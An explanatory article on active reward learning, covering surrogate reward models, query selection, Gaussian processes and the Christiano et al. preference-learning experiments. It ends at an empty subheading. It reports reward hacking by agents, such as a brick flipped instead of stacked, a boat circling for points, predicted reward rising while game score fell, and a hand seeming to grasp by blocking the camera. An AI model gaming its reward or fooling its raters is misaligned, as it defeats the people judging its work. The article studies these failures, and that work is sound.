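# Active reward learning: training a surrogate reward model from few human judgements, and how the surrogate fails

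## Why a model stands in for the human judge

Active reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training an agent, such as a robot or a language model, towards a goal that nobody has written as a formula. A person judges a small part of the agent's behaviour, a statistical model fitted to those judgements scores the rest, and an algorithm chooses the further judgements that should improve the model most. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. They overlap with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit large language models to people's preferences.

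### Reward, policy and trajectory

In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues had a five-fingered hand on a robot arm learn to pick up a small cardboard box. The box measured 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 centimetres and contained 350 grams of metal bars, so that a weak grip would drop it and the hand could not get hold of it by crumpling the sides. The robot had no camera. Its only information was the forces at its fingertips, which it computed from the torques in its joints.

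In each attempt the fingers close, the arm lifts, and the box comes up or slips. The record of everything the robot and the box did during one attempt is a trajectory. The rule by which the robot chooses its movements is its policy. Here the policy set the hand's fifteen joints, with some randomness, so that one attempt differed from the next. A reward is a number attached to a trajectory, higher for better behaviour. Learning consists in changing the policy, written π, so as to raise the average reward of the trajectories τ that it produces:

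J(π) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π.

The algorithms that do this work with almost any reward function R, whatever its source. The true reward is the score that would express what the person wants, in this case a grasp that holds when nudged and keeps the box upright. In simulations, researchers can write the true reward themselves, but outside them nobody observes it directly.

### Why hand-written rewards fail

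Engineers usually write R as a formula. For the box, Daniel and colleagues tried a formula that targeted a certain total force across the fingers, and the hand learned to lift the box but not to keep its orientation. They called this formula naive, and a more careful one might have done better. But robotics has many careful formulas for grasp stability, and the studies Daniel and colleagues cite found that these formulas produced worse grasps than people taught by guiding the robot's hand.

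A reward for final success alone is often too rare to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. Each added reward is another place to make a mistake. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. One of their reward functions gave 0.125 for coming close to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1.0 for completing the stack. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes how an agent in this project was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face and flipped the brick over. According to a correction in the comments on *Specification gaming* at the forum LessWrong, the agent instead received a fixed bonus for "grasping" once the bottom face was more than 3 centimetres up. In both accounts,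 the agent got the reward without stacking the bricks. In the boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the shaping reward was for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the formula for the Lego task should also have required the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Such conditions are easy to leave out, even though they seem obvious in hindsight. They add that better learning algorithms make these omissions more serious, since a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would never reach. A person who watches the arm flip the brick can see that the task has failed without a list of conditions. The reason to replace the formula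 with a human judge is that people can recognise success more easily than they can define it.

### Why a person cannot rate every attempt

A query is one question to the human, and a label is the answer. In some methods the human rates a single trajectory, and in others the human chooses the better of two. Daniel and colleagues chose ratings, on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000, partly because ratings can carry more information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, whereas the psychologist George Miller's review of experiments estimated that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits about a one-dimensional stimulus, or roughly three to fifteen distinguishable levels. Daniel and colleagues also concede that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones, and that human ratings are noisy. Much of the later work uses comparisons.

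Whichever form the query takes, judging every attempt would take too much of the human's time. If the policy needs a million attempts and each rating takes five seconds, rating them all would take about 1,389 hours, or 174 eight-hour working days. Rating one attempt in a thousand would take 83 minutes. That proportion is realistic. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a deep-learning system in which the human reviewed about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, and around 900 answers were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

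Labour is the largest obstacle to using a human judge directly, but not the only one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that an algorithm waiting for a human reward at each step can learn no faster than the human answers, and that people find it hard to give numerical rewards consistently.

### The surrogate and what it is not

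The solution is to fit a model to the labels the person gives and use its predictions as the reward for all other attempts. This model is called the surrogate reward model, or surrogate. In the box example, it takes the set of fingertip forces at the end of an attempt and predicts the rating the person would have given. The learning algorithm then maximises J(π) as before, with the prediction in place of R.

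A surrogate saves effort only if it needs far fewer labels than the policy needs attempts. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) claim in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* that a complicated task typically takes many attempts to learn, but that fewer samples often suffice for a good estimate of the reward. One reason to believe this is that the quality of a result may depend on only a few quantities, even when producing the result takes a great many. In one of their simulations, the controller of a five-jointed arm had 100 parameters, while the surrogate had to learn a function of only five numbers. The saving depends on someone finding the right quantities, and Daniel and colleagues assume that the designer supplies suitable features, as the designer of a hand-written reward would.

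A hand-written formula and a learned surrogate are both proxies for the true reward. An engineer fixes the formula before training, whereas the surrogate is estimated from people's judgements of actual behaviour, and new labels can correct it during training. In active versions of the method, the surrogate also has a measure of uncertainty, which a formula lacks. Even so, the surrogate may differ from the true reward. Kaufmann and colleagues note the tacit assumption that the best policy under the learned function is also the best under the true one, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that an agent can game a learned reward that fails to capture what the designer wanted.

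Inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward from human input, but the input is demonstrations. A person performs the task, and the algorithm looks for a reward under which that performance would be good. The person must be able to perform the task, often through the robot's own body, and some skills are hard to demonstrate that way. Daniel and colleagues give the example of throwing a basketball. Kaufmann and colleagues raise three further objections: many different rewards can explain the same demonstration, the agent struggles to outperform its teacher, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Where demonstrations are available, however, learning from them is a strong alternative. Daniel and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated movement that had to pass through two given points. Learning from demonstrations was ahead after five interactions,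 with a score of 994 to 971, but learning from ratings had a slight lead after twenty, 999 to 996.

Bayesian optimisation is closer to active reward learning, and the two are easy to confuse because both fit a probabilistic model to a few measurements that are hard to obtain. Bayesian optimisation uses its model to search for the maximum of a function. For the box, it would model the rating directly as a function of the joint settings, try the most promising settings, and need a rating from the person after every attempt. Active reward learning instead models the rating as a function of the outcome, and the reinforcement learning algorithm learns which settings lead to which outcomes. That learning can take any number of attempts without requiring ratings from the person. On the simulated arm with 100 parameters, Bayesian optimisation had not found a good solution after 50 ratings, and active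 reward learning did significantly better with the same number.

### From answers to a reward

A rating is already a number, so the surrogate can treat it as the true reward plus random error. A comparison is not, and turning comparisons into a reward takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, by which the chance that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

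P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Suppose a firm, upright grasp has a reward of 2.0 and a firm but tilted one has a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82, that the person picks the upright grasp. The probability is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows, so under this model mistakes are most likely when the rewards are close.

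To fit the surrogate, the algorithm runs this calculation in reverse, looking for the reward function that gives the observed answers the highest probability. The answers don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, since adding 100 to both rewards in the example leaves the difference at 1.5 and the prediction at 82%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore advise interpreting a learned reward only through the rankings it implies, or fixing its zero point by convention.

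The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved a policy from an earlier one. It is the average, over behaviours drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each behaviour's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It is zero only when the two policies are identical. Daniel and colleagues capped the divergence between successive policies so that earlier labels would stay informative. In the language-model methods that Liu and colleagues survey, the algorithm instead subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward.

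### Choosing the questions

The word "active" refers to active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the algorithm selects the examples that people label. A simplified version of the box task shows the benefit. Suppose the person accepts any grasp whose total force exceeds some threshold, and there are a thousand possible thresholds. Asking about a grasp in the middle of the range rules out half of them, whichever way the person answers. Ten such questions are enough to find the threshold, because ten halvings reduce 1,024 possibilities to one. Asking about a grasp stronger than every possible threshold would rule out nothing, because the person would accept it whatever the threshold.

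Real rewards depend on more than one quantity and real answers contain errors, so no practical method halves the possibilities so cleanly. The same principle still applies, and a method should choose questions on which the reward functions that still fit the data disagree. It should target epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels would remove. If a person finds two grasps equally good, their answer is random and a prediction of 50% is already correct. A method that asked the human about every pair with a prediction near 50% would use many labels on such pairs and learn little from them.

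Reward learning also differs from most active learning because an accurate reward is only a means to a competent policy. Knowing precisely how bad each bad grasp is may not improve the policy at all. The algorithms that choose queries differ mainly in how they account for this.

### Origins

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach to two groups that arrived at it independently in 2011, one around Riad Akrour and the other around Weiwei Cheng. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) describe a loop in which the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the algorithm estimates a score from the rankings and uses it to search for the next policy. Their motivation was swarm robotics, where what matters is the collective behaviour, and an expert who can recognise a good swarm may not know how to reward or demonstrate the movements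 of one robot.

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added active selection, choosing each new demonstration partly for what the expert's answer would settle. The method considered all the scoring functions consistent with the rankings so far and divided them into those that would place the new behaviour above the previous best and those that would not. It then preferred demonstrations expected to do well on average across both groups. On two simulated problems, a car that must climb out of a valley and the dosing of a cancer drug, about fifteen rankings were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only seven rounds on one problem and two on the other, but it started from an expert's demonstration, while APRIL received only one bit of information from each ranking.

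Also in 2012, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli) made the questions easier to answer by showing the expert two short clips that began in the same state. The method inferred the expert's preferred policy directly, without a reward model. On the car problem, 50 chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones, largely because the two clips in a random pair tended to look almost alike. On a swinging two-link robot, the choice of queries hardly mattered because 25 random ones were enough.

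In these two 2012 studies, a computer program took the place of the human expert. In APRIL it ranked by a fixed rule, and in Wilson and colleagues' experiments it compared each clip with a known target policy and made random errors. The results are therefore evidence about how many questions an algorithm needs when the answers fit its assumptions, but they provide little evidence about how people answer. In the 2014 box-grasping work, a person gave numerical ratings to a real robot's grasps, and the surrogate attached an error bar to every prediction. The 2017 system later applied the idea to neural networks.

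### The argument for the method

If the following five premises hold, a policy trained on the surrogate should also score well on the true reward, with people spending only a small fraction of the time they would need to rate everything.

1. People judge behaviour more easily than they specify it. The flipped Lego brick supports this for tasks in which success is plain to see. The premise demands more where a judge would need time or expertise to tell good work from bad.

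2. People's answers reveal a stable reward plus noise. The Bradley–Terry model and the error term for ratings both presuppose one fixed reward behind all the answers. Random slips cancel out as labels accumulate, but a mistake that every judge makes in the same direction becomes part of what the surrogate learns.

3. The surrogate generalises correctly from few labels. When a person rates a thousand attempts out of a million, the other 999,000 scores are predictions about behaviour that nobody has judged.

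4. The surrogate's uncertainty marks where it is wrong. The algorithm spends its queries where the estimated uncertainty is high, so an error that comes with high confidence may never lead to a question.

5. The surrogate stays accurate where the policy goes. Training moves the policy towards whatever the surrogate scores highly, which can be far from the behaviour that people labelled. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, builds his definition of reward hacking on this gap: the agent pursues a proxy tied to one range of behaviour, and does worse by the true objective once it has left that range.

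## How the surrogate and the policy are trained together

Daniel and colleagues trained the surrogate and the policy side by side, because training either one first would fail. Without a surrogate, the policy has no reward to learn from. If the surrogate were finished first, a person would have to rate the attempts of an untrained policy, which mostly drops the box, and the surrogate would have hardly any data on what good grasps have in common. When the two are trained together, the person has better grasps to rate as the policy improves, and the new ratings make the surrogate more accurate for the kind of grasp the policy now produces.

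The robot also cannot ask about good grasps before it has made any. An algorithm could easily find fingertip forces that would be informative to rate, but the robot does not know which joint settings would produce those forces, or whether any would. Learning this would usually take far more attempts than learning the task. Daniel and colleagues therefore asked only for ratings of attempts the robot had already made.

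### One round of training

In the box experiment, each round of training went as follows.

1. The robot draws 15 sets of joint settings from its current policy and tries one grasp with each.
2. The software reduces each attempt to a few numbers, called the outcome. For the box, these are the strengths of the forces at the fingertips.
3. The surrogate gives each outcome o a predicted reward μ(o) and a standard deviation σ(o), which is larger where the prediction is less certain.
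4. The learning algorithm updates the policy, using μ(o) as the reward.
5. An acquisition function, a formula that scores possible queries by how useful their answers should be, nominates one of the outcomes produced so far.
6. If the person has already rated that outcome, or if σ(o) is small compared with the noise in the person's ratings, the questions stop and the next round begins. Otherwise the robot repeats the grasp in front of the person, who rates it. The algorithm refits the surrogate and returns to step 5.

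A round can therefore include several queries or none. The order above follows the pseudocode. In their prose description, Daniel and colleagues put the queries before the policy update. That makes more sense in the first round, when the surrogate has no ratings and predicts zero for every grasp. In later rounds, the two orders differ only by a delay of one round.

Step 4 updates the policy with relative entropy policy search. This algorithm gives each attempt a weight proportional to exp(A/η), where A is the amount by which the predicted reward exceeds a baseline, and then fits the new policy to the weighted joint settings. If the predicted rewards of two attempts differ by η, the one with the higher prediction gets about 2.7 times the weight of the other. The algorithm derives η from the cap on the KL divergence between successive policies. A tight cap leads to a large η, nearly equal weights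 and a small change in the policy. Other learning algorithms can also update the policy, and Daniel and colleagues used one to solve a simple simulated task.

The policy update uses only the predicted reward μ, not its uncertainty σ. A grasp with a predicted reward of 500 has the same influence whether σ is 10 or 400, so step 4 doesn't keep the policy away from outcomes whose predicted reward is high only because the surrogate has little data on them. Steps 5 and 6 protect against such mistakes, because an outcome with a high prediction and high uncertainty is a likely candidate for a query.

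### The Gaussian process and the decision to ask

The surrogate in these experiments is a Gaussian process, a statistical model built on the assumption that similar outcomes have similar rewards. A function called the kernel measures the similarity of two outcomes o and o′:

k(o, o′) = θ₀² exp(−‖o − o′‖² / 2θ₁²).

The scale θ₀ sets how widely rewards vary. The length θ₁ sets how far apart two outcomes can be before a rating of one is little help in predicting the reward of the other. The random error in the ratings has variance β. An optimiser chooses θ₀, θ₁ and β to fit the ratings.

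Suppose the person has rated n outcomes, and let r be the list of ratings. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the rated outcomes, plus β on the diagonal, and let kₒ be the list of kernel values between a new outcome o and each of the rated ones. The prediction for o is then a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

μ(o) = kₒᵀ K⁻¹ r

σ²(o) = k(o, o) − kₒᵀ K⁻¹ kₒ.

The mean is a weighted sum of the ratings, and the ratings of nearby outcomes generally count most. It returns to zero, the middle of the rating scale, for outcomes far from all the rated ones. The variance equals θ₀² before any ratings exist, and ratings of nearby outcomes reduce it.

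The robot asks for a rating only if

σ(o) / √β > λ,

where λ is a threshold that the designer sets. Both σ and √β are standard deviations on the rating scale, so the ratio compares the surrogate's uncertainty with the noise in a single answer. The pseudocode prints β without the square root, but the text has the root, and only that version compares like with like.

As an example of the rule, suppose θ₀ = θ₁ = 1, β = 0.1, and the person has rated a single outcome, at position 0, as 1. K is then 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. For a new outcome at distance 1, the kernel value is exp(−1/2) = 0.607. The mean is 0.607/1.1 = 0.55, and the variance is 1 − 0.607²/1.1 = 0.67, so σ is 0.82. The ratio σ/√β is 0.82/0.316 = 2.6, which is above a threshold of, say, 1.3, so the robot asks the person to rate the new outcome.

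At distance 0 the kernel value is 1 and the mean is 0.91, which is below the actual rating because the model treats part of that rating as noise. The variance is 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.091, so σ is 0.30 and the ratio is 0.95. The robot does not ask for another rating because, after one rating, the surrogate's uncertainty is already smaller than the error expected in another.

The right λ depends on the task. On Daniel and colleagues' simulated arm, performance held steady up to a λ of 1.3. At 1.5 the robot asked about half as many questions, with a moderate loss of performance, and at 2 the results were getting worse. Yet they set λ to 3 for the real hand. In the example above, a λ of 3 would rule out a query at distance 1 but allow one at distance 2, where the ratio is 3.1. A λ of 5 would rule out every query, because the ratio can never exceed 1/√0.1, or about 3.2. In their 2015 paper, Daniel and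 colleagues add β to the variance, which raises the two ratios in the example to 2.8 and 1.4 and keeps the ratio from falling below 1. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition of σ and the fitted noise.

The formula for the variance does not include the ratings r. If the surrogate predicts 0.9 for a grasp and the person rates it −1, σ still falls around that grasp, just as it would if the prediction had been right. A surprising rating can raise σ only when the optimiser refits θ₀, θ₁ and β. With those three fixed, σ measures how far an outcome lies from the rated ones, not how wrong the prediction is.

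### The grasping trials

On the real hand, Daniel and colleagues ran three trials of ten rounds each, or 150 attempts per trial. The person rated 6 attempts (4%) in the first trial, 12 (8%) in the second and 27 (18%) in the third. To measure progress, the experimenters afterwards graded grasps as −1 if the box stayed down or slipped when nudged, 0 if the grip held but the box had turned, and 1 if the grip held and the box was upright. Neither the surrogate nor the policy received these grades. In all three trials the robot learned to grasp the box successfully.

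The third trial used 27 ratings because the outermost joint of the robot's thumb failed after about 80 attempts. The grasp it had learned stopped working, and the robot began to try other ways of holding the box. These produced fingertip forces far from any that the person had rated, so σ was high and the robot asked for a burst of new ratings. With these it learned a different grasp that worked without the joint. This shows what the uncertainty estimate is for, although it happened only once. A surrogate without one would have kept scoring the unfamiliar grasps with no sign that its predictions were unreliable.

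The hand-written formula for total force failed to keep the box upright, but it still produced a reliable lift in two of its three trials and in ten of the last 15 grasps of the third. The surrogate had the same inputs as the formula, with no direct measurement of the box's angle. It could reward upright grasps only because they produced a recognisable pattern in the forces. To reward them with a formula, an engineer would have had to find that pattern and write it down.

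Daniel and colleagues then gave the robot a wooden pestle, 18 centimetres long and thicker at one end, and trained a new policy with the six grasp ratings from the first box trial and no further queries. The robot learned to grip the pestle firmly. The transfer worked because the surrogate scores forces rather than joint settings. The hand needed new joint positions for the pestle, but similar forces still meant a good grip. However, the two objects were of roughly similar size, and the experiment consisted of a single trial.

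All these results depend on the designer's features. The kernel in the 2015 paper can learn to discount an irrelevant feature, but no number of ratings can make up for a missing one. If two grasps produced identical forces and only one kept the box upright, the surrogate would have to give them the same score.

Even so, choosing features can be easier than writing a reward. In a later experiment, Daniel and colleagues had a robot swing a hanging pendulum up to the vertical, which required first swinging it the other way to build momentum. They added the pendulum's total energy over the attempt as a feature. They could not easily have said what value this feature should take, but the surrogate learned it from the ratings. The robot managed the swing with about eight ratings on average. A new acquisition function called expected policy divergence selected which attempts to rate.

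The other limit is that the authors themselves gave the ratings in the real-robot experiments. They knew what the surrogate took as input and what consistent ratings would look like, and they left testing how well non-experts would do to future work. More recent evidence suggests that the difference matters. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) presents a method that uses the order of the rating categories but not their numerical values. In its user study, participants reported that rating robot tasks took little mental effort, but the results varied widely between participants.

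### Gaussian processes for comparisons

Gaussian processes can also learn from comparisons, but the formulas for the mean and variance are no longer exact, because the answer "A is better" is not a number with normally distributed error. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard approximation, which finds the most probable rewards given the answers and fits a normal distribution around them.

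One experiment compared a Gaussian process surrogate with a linear one, which adds up the features with fixed weights, on a robot arm that played a form of mini-golf with eight targets. Each of ten users privately assigned the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot, which didn't know where the targets were, varied the speed and angle of its shots and asked which of two shots the user preferred. After 15 actively chosen comparisons, the Gaussian process correctly predicted 74% of the users' answers to new questions, and the linear surrogate predicted 62%. The users also gave the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 with the Gaussian process and 3.4 with the linear surrogate. The linear surrogate did worse because a linear reward always has its maximum at the edge of the range, at the fastest or slowest shot and the widest angle, so it cannot express a preference for a target in the middle.

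The choice of questions mattered too, since a Gaussian process with 15 random comparisons also reached only 62%. These percentages are rough because there were only ten users with five test questions each, but the differences were statistically significant. Gaussian processes also outperformed linear surrogates in the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), where a Gaussian process kept improving with more queries while a linear surrogate levelled off with more than 10% of its predicted preferences still wrong.

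Gaussian processes remain useful when a few well-chosen features describe the behaviour. Bıyık and colleagues note that they require heavy computation when there are many features, and that using the raw trajectory as the input is usually unrealistic. In a video game played from the screen, for example, four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels amount to 28,224 numbers, with no indication of which ones matter.

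### Neural networks and video clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used neural networks for both the policy and the surrogate. Their tasks involved eight simulated robots and seven Atari games. They used the same loop structure as Daniel and colleagues, whom they cite for the idea of choosing queries by the surrogate's uncertainty.

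The main change to the loop is that its three parts run at the same time instead of taking turns. One process runs the policy and improves it against the current surrogate, another picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, and the third fits the surrogate to the person's answers. The reward therefore changes while the policy is learning from it, so Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that cope well with this. They also rescaled the surrogate's output to keep its spread constant.

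In the experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", people first answered a batch of questions comparing examples of behaviour from an untrained, random policy. These made up a quarter of all comparisons on the robot tasks and numbered 500 on Atari. On Atari, the surrogate trained on them before the policy started to learn, because a policy that starts out on an untrained surrogate may learn bad behaviour that it never unlearns. The questions then continued at a falling rate, which had halved after two million time steps on the robot tasks. This schedule is a compromise between having a usable surrogate early and keeping some questions for behaviour that appears only later.

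#### The comparisons

The person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the software discards the pair. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in the range where this held, and the contractors averaged three to five seconds per answer.

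The surrogate assigns a reward to every moment of a clip, and the reward of the clip, R(A), is the sum. The Bradley–Terry model then turns two sums into a probability, with one correction. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))) + 0.05.

For the upright and tilted grasps, with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, this correction lowers the predicted preference from 82% to 79%. It matters more when the difference in reward is large. If clip A is better by 10, the plain model puts the chance that a person picks B at about 1 in 22,000, so the fitting procedure would distort the rewards to make a single accidental choice of B more probable. With the correction, the chance is about 1 in 20, and an accidental choice has little effect on the rewards.

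The surrogate is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement. The reward is the average of their rescaled outputs, and the difference between their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty, in place of the σ of a Gaussian process. To choose which pairs of clips to ask people about, the software draws ten times as many pairs as it needs from the policy's latest behaviour and keeps those on which the networks' predicted preferences differ most.

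#### The results

On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also replaced the human raters with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Policies trained with 1,400 of the program's comparisons did slightly better than those trained with the true reward, possibly because the surrogate also rewards behaviour that usually leads up to a reward, which makes the task easier to learn. Human comparisons were half to fully as useful as the program's, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful. The written guide had told the raters to put standing upright first, which turned out to be a helpful intermediate goal.

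The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. Training on people's answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from the program. In Enduro, a racing game, human labels led to better play than the true score did with the same learning algorithm, because the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q\*bert, the policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the policy never matched one trained on the true score, even when the program gave the answers.

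Each result with human labels comes from a single run, whereas the other curves are averages of three or five, so small differences between the results with human and program labels mean little. Written guides also helped the raters. The guide for Hopper, a one-legged robot, put moving to the right first and used height as the tiebreaker. This is close to a reward function in words, and the raters mainly had to apply it. The benchmark tasks therefore show that a surrogate can recover a known reward from a few hundred or a few thousand answers, but they don't show that it can learn a goal that nobody can write down.

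The better evidence comes from behaviours for which no reward existed. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the simulated robot Hopper learned to backflip from roughly 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. A reward that OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing by hand also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a policy for Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300, although changes in the background confused it. Christiano and colleagues gave all of these judgements themselves, as Daniel and colleagues had done. Human raters can also misjudge what they see. In one of OpenAI's tests, a robot hand only seemed to be grasping an object because it had moved between the object and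 the camera.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues ran six ablations, experiments that each remove or replace only one component, to find out which parts of the system mattered. The program gave all the answers, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

| Change to the system | Result |
|---|---|
| Random pairs of clips instead of those with the most disagreement | Better on some tasks |
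| One network instead of three, with random pairs | Learning curves only, no stated conclusion |
| All questions before training, none during it | Poor, with bizarre behaviour in some cases |
| No penalty on large network weights, only dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) | Learning curves only, no stated conclusion |
| Single frames instead of clips (robots only) | Many more comparisons needed for the same performance |
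| The clip's true total reward as the label, instead of a comparison | Much worse on the robots, no consistent difference on Atari |

None of the six tested the 10% error assumption. Since the program made no errors, these experiments could not have shown its benefit anyway.

In the last row, the surrogate was trained on perfect numerical scores. Scores can carry more information than comparisons, but the surrogate did worse with them on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the rewards varied so much in size that the scores were hard to predict. The disadvantage disappeared in the Atari games, where they had limited all rewards to the range from −1 to 1. They also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

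The timing of the questions made a large difference. In the Atari version of this ablation, the surrogate received 5,000 labels before training, almost as many as the 5,500 of the full system, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the poor results. All the labels were for behaviour from an untrained policy, and the surrogate captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never learned to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

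A follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), shows that a surrogate may not be safe to reuse even after a full training run. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze surrogates from successful runs on nine games and trained new policies on them from scratch. This did not work significantly better than training with continuing feedback in any game, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose while the game score fell. When raters kept answering questions during training, they could mark down behaviour that raised only the predicted reward as soon as it became common.

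For the pestle, by contrast, a frozen surrogate with six ratings was enough. The grasping policy set 15 joints once per attempt, its reward depended on a handful of forces, and the cap on the KL divergence kept each change to the policy small. An Atari policy makes thousands of decisions from raw images and has far more ways to reach a screen that the surrogate misjudges.

The evidence for choosing questions by disagreement is weaker than the evidence for asking them throughout training. Christiano and colleagues call their selection rule "a crude approximation" and say it impaired performance on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than random choice and slowed the surrogate's updates, so they picked clips at random.

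Developers of language models later adopted the loop, using pairs of written answers instead of video clips, but the standard version also left out the uncertainty estimate. Its reward models predict a single score and do not account for epistemic uncertainty, as *RewardUQ* (2026) points out. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds back an uncertainty estimate, for the last layer of the reward model, and an acquisition function that uses it to choose the questions.

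## Measuring what the surrogate does not know

A predicted preference of 50% can come from noise in the person's answers or from a lack of data, and only a lack of data is a reason to ask for another judgement. If a reward model predicts only a single score, its output doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

Suppose an ensemble of ten reward models predicts the person's preferences for two pairs of grasps in the box task. The grasps in the familiar pair are about equally good and resemble many that the person has already compared. All ten models predict a 50% chance that the person prefers grasp A. In the unfamiliar pair, grasp A uses a grip that the robot has only just found. Five models predict a 90% chance that the person prefers it, and the other five predict 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs.

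To tell the pairs apart, count the answer as 1 if the person prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that a model assigns to A. The variance of the answer then has two parts:

Var(answer) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

Var(p), the epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the models disagree. E[p(1 − p)], the aleatoric uncertainty, is the average noise the models predict in the answer. Entropy, measured in bits, also splits into an epistemic and an aleatoric part.

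| | Familiar pair | Unfamiliar pair |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from disagreement | 0 | 0.16 |
| Variance from noise | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the ten predictions | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Difference between the two entropies | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

An answer about the familiar pair would leave all ten models as probable as before. If the person prefers A in the unfamiliar pair, the models that predicted 90% become nine times as probable as the others. The difference in entropy is the information gain, which some query rules maximise.

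This split assumes that the randomness is in the answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each behaviour has one fixed reward, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. *RewardUQ* adopts this view but notes that other methods fit a normal distribution to the reward of each behaviour. A wider distribution moves the predicted preference closer to 50%. The width represents noise, so a large width is no reason to ask for more labels.

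Comparisons also leave the zero point of the reward undetermined. Two models can predict the same preferences even if one scores every grasp 100 points higher than the other. An algorithm that measured disagreement on single scores would mistake this difference for uncertainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each compared pair towards zero. Christiano and colleagues measured disagreement on predicted preferences, where any constant added to all of a model's scores cancels out. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, train a model that reads both answers together and predicts only the difference in reward.

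### The estimators and their costs

In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty σ grows with distance from the rated outcomes. Computing it requires inverting a matrix with one row per rated outcome. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of rated outcomes, so ten times as many take about a thousand times as long. For σ to be useful, distance in the chosen features must also reflect how similar outcomes are, which is rarely true of raw text or images.

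Xu and colleagues use a language model to compute features and apply an approximate Gaussian process to them. They also limit how much some layers can stretch distances, so that inputs unlike the training data stay far from it. The model computes a raw reward difference g and an uncertainty u, which is at least 1 and grows with distance from the training data. It then predicts a reward difference of g/u. With g = 3, the predicted preference is 95% when u = 1 and 73% when u = 3, so predictions for unfamiliar pairs move towards 50%. The method needs only one model and one pass per pair.

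A bootstrapped ensemble, like the three networks of Christiano and colleagues, is simpler to build. Its members should agree where the labels determine the reward and differ elsewhere. Training, storing and running five networks takes about five times the resources needed for one, which is manageable for a small robot controller but demanding for a large language model.

#### Small heads with fixed random networks

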